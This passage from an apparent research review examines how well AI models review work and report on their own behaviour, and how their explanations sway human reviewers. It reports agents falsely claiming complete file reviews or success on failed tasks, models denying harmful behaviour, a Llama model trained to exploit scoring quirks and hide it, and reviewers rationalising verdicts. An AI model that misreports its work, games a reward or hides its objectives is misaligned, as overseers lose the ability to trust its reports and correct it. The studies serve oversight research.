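A reviewer may also overlook bad reasoning because it accepts the conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 237 solutions that three models had written to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but an error in the reasoning. The researchers used annotations from physicists and language models to identify the first false step in each faulty solution.

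Eight models reviewed the solutions under conditions that differed in what the models were told about the right answer. In the last condition below, they gave a verdict before seeing the answer and could then revise their verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions the reviewers flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed.

| What the reviewer saw | Balanced accuracy | First errors located exactly |
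|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The right answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The right answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| The same certified answer, after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The certified answer seems to make the models much better reviewers, but a program that flagged every solution with a wrong answer would do even better without reading any of the reasoning. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

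The reviewers' improvement also came from comparing answers. Knowing the right answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. For solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the share they flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). Only 24 solutions were of this kind, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in just two of them.

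Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the reviewers false certified answers. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the reviewers flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. Without a reference answer, reviewers had located the exact error in 177 cases. Given the matching false answer, they passed the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the true answer.

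The reviewers also flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when the false reference answer conflicted with them. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they faulted a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. They apparently started from a verdict and then produced a reason for it, much as a model does when it rationalizes an answer. Stronger reviewers were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of wrong solutions without a reference answer, but only 19% when given a false one that matched the solution.

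These figures don't measure self-review, because nobody certifies the answer when a model reviews its own work. But a model that treats its own answer as settled may behave much like a reviewer given a false certificate. One of the reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. It was not significantly more likely to miss errors in its own solutions when it read them in a fresh context, though the test could have detected only a difference of about 20 points or more.

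Having reviewers give a verdict before they saw the certified answer preserved the improvement in locating errors, with little change in overall accuracy. It did not fully protect correct verdicts, because reviewers still withdrew some correct flags after seeing the answer. Compared with merely asking reviewers to reconsider, showing them the answer increased withdrawals by 41 points for sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and by 19 points for solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, where withdrawing was wrong. Overseers who use this method should therefore keep the first verdict on record after a reviewer revises it.

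### Reports of finished work

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, usually end with a report of what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

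The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs, they falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% they did not mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. (A language model sorted the reports into these categories, with the record of which files the agent had read in front of it.)

The agents had the record of their actions in context, so a lack of information can't explain these false claims. The claims also hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. An overseer with the log can check such claims without relying on the model's honesty.

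Independent checks may also discourage false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents in simulated customer service claimed success in 44% to 52% of their failures on some tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on tasks where a separate simulated user could check the result. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

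Asking a model how it tends to behave is even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), what models said they would do barely predicted what they did (average correlation 0.04), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. A fluent account of a bias is not evidence of good judgement either, as Lee found with DeepSeek.

### Rewarding honest reports

Models trained only to get answers right can vary widely in how often they admit failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but this training rewarded only right answers. After training, it solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures, depending on the run.

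Ten continuations from one saved point halfway through training differed only in their random sampling, yet they ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that reports no error failed to notice it or noticed it and didn't report it. In a related test, the researchers trained the model to use a polite phrase only when the prompt contained a certain marker, and 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Training can apparently make a behaviour reliable if it specifies when the behaviour should occur.

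OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, directly trains a model to report on its own behaviour. According to Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) in *Split Personality Training*, the model writes a confession after its main answer and receives a reward for honesty that is separate from its task reward. Admitting a fault should therefore not reduce the reward for its answer. They report that these confessions seldom missed misbehaviour.

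Honesty about simple mistakes can carry over to more serious matters. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on school-level questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. In each example, a user asked whether the answer was true and the model replied honestly. They then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline.

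Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective. Afterwards, it admitted to one in almost every run that had one (F1 of 0.98) and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs that didn't. But the model was reporting an instruction that was still in its context. It admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so the test doesn't show that the model could judge its own success.

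Dietz and colleagues trained a reviewer inside the model by adding a small set of weights that are switched on only after the model has answered, so training the reviewer can't change the answers. They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and to deny doing so. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed this behaviour and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to the behaviour. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses flagged 46.1%, so the reviewer probably used information inside the trained model that the ordinary one lacked.

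*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a similar idea. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains that role to answer questions about the assistant. The correct answers come from the assistant's actual behavior. The table shows how well several methods detected problems such as deferring to a user's opinion, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code.

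| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| A stronger outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking an assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Asking an assistant trained on questions about itself | 0.877 |
| Asking the separate observer | 0.907 |

Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's internal state helped. But all these scores come from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible verdict. When the observer reasoned in writing and stated a probability, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as the outside model's 0.822. Someone who reads only the observer's written report may therefore lose much of its advantage. The study covers a single model, and its test of cheating on coding tasks had only 40 items.

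### Errors that an honest model can't report

These results are the strongest case for self-reports, but they mostly concern facts the model could have known. In Li and colleagues' test, the secret objective was in the prompt, and in Dietz and colleagues' test, training had taught the model the quirks it exploited.

The observer's tests have a similar limit. One checks whether the assistant gave a false answer when a user mentioned a harmful purpose. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it differed from the assistant's usual answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the assistant always made the same mistake, it would be scored as truthful.

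*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that a model can honestly report only what it knows about itself, and that it can sincerely misdescribe what it did. If a model makes 100 errors and is aware of 40, a perfectly honest report would reveal only those 40. In the Ban Pa Sak example, a model that thought its point about the mountains was sound could honestly report that 25.3 was correct.

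Rewarding honesty therefore doesn't address entrenchment directly. If a rationalization has made a model more confident in a wrong answer, its honest report may reflect that inflated confidence. None of these studies tests this, because none compares reports on the same error with and without a rationale in the context.

### How explanations affect human reviewers

People often have to decide whether to accept a model's work, and its explanation may influence their judgment as much as it influences the model's own review. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations were rationalizations, because the models wrote them after choosing their answers. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the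 subjects.

People given the models' usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities about whether an answer was right.

In a second experiment, people read a long explanation, a short one or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

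Wording that matched the model's own probability did help, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by selecting the ratings people had given when the wording happened to match. These ratings were better calibrated than ratings based on the usual explanations, and they separated right from wrong answers more accurately. The models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

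A confident tone can also make people less critical. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might", 47.0% when its tone was neutral and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely", but their trust in the model hardly changed.

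These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the fall may reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect of tone was largest for missing steps, which were already the hardest errors to notice. People spotted 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

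Missing steps were also the most common error in real explanations from six models, and the hardest for models to detect as reviewers. One model detected 31% of them when given a general prompt and 79% when the prompt listed the possible kinds of error, wrongly flagging 20% of sound explanations in both cases. A prompt that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.
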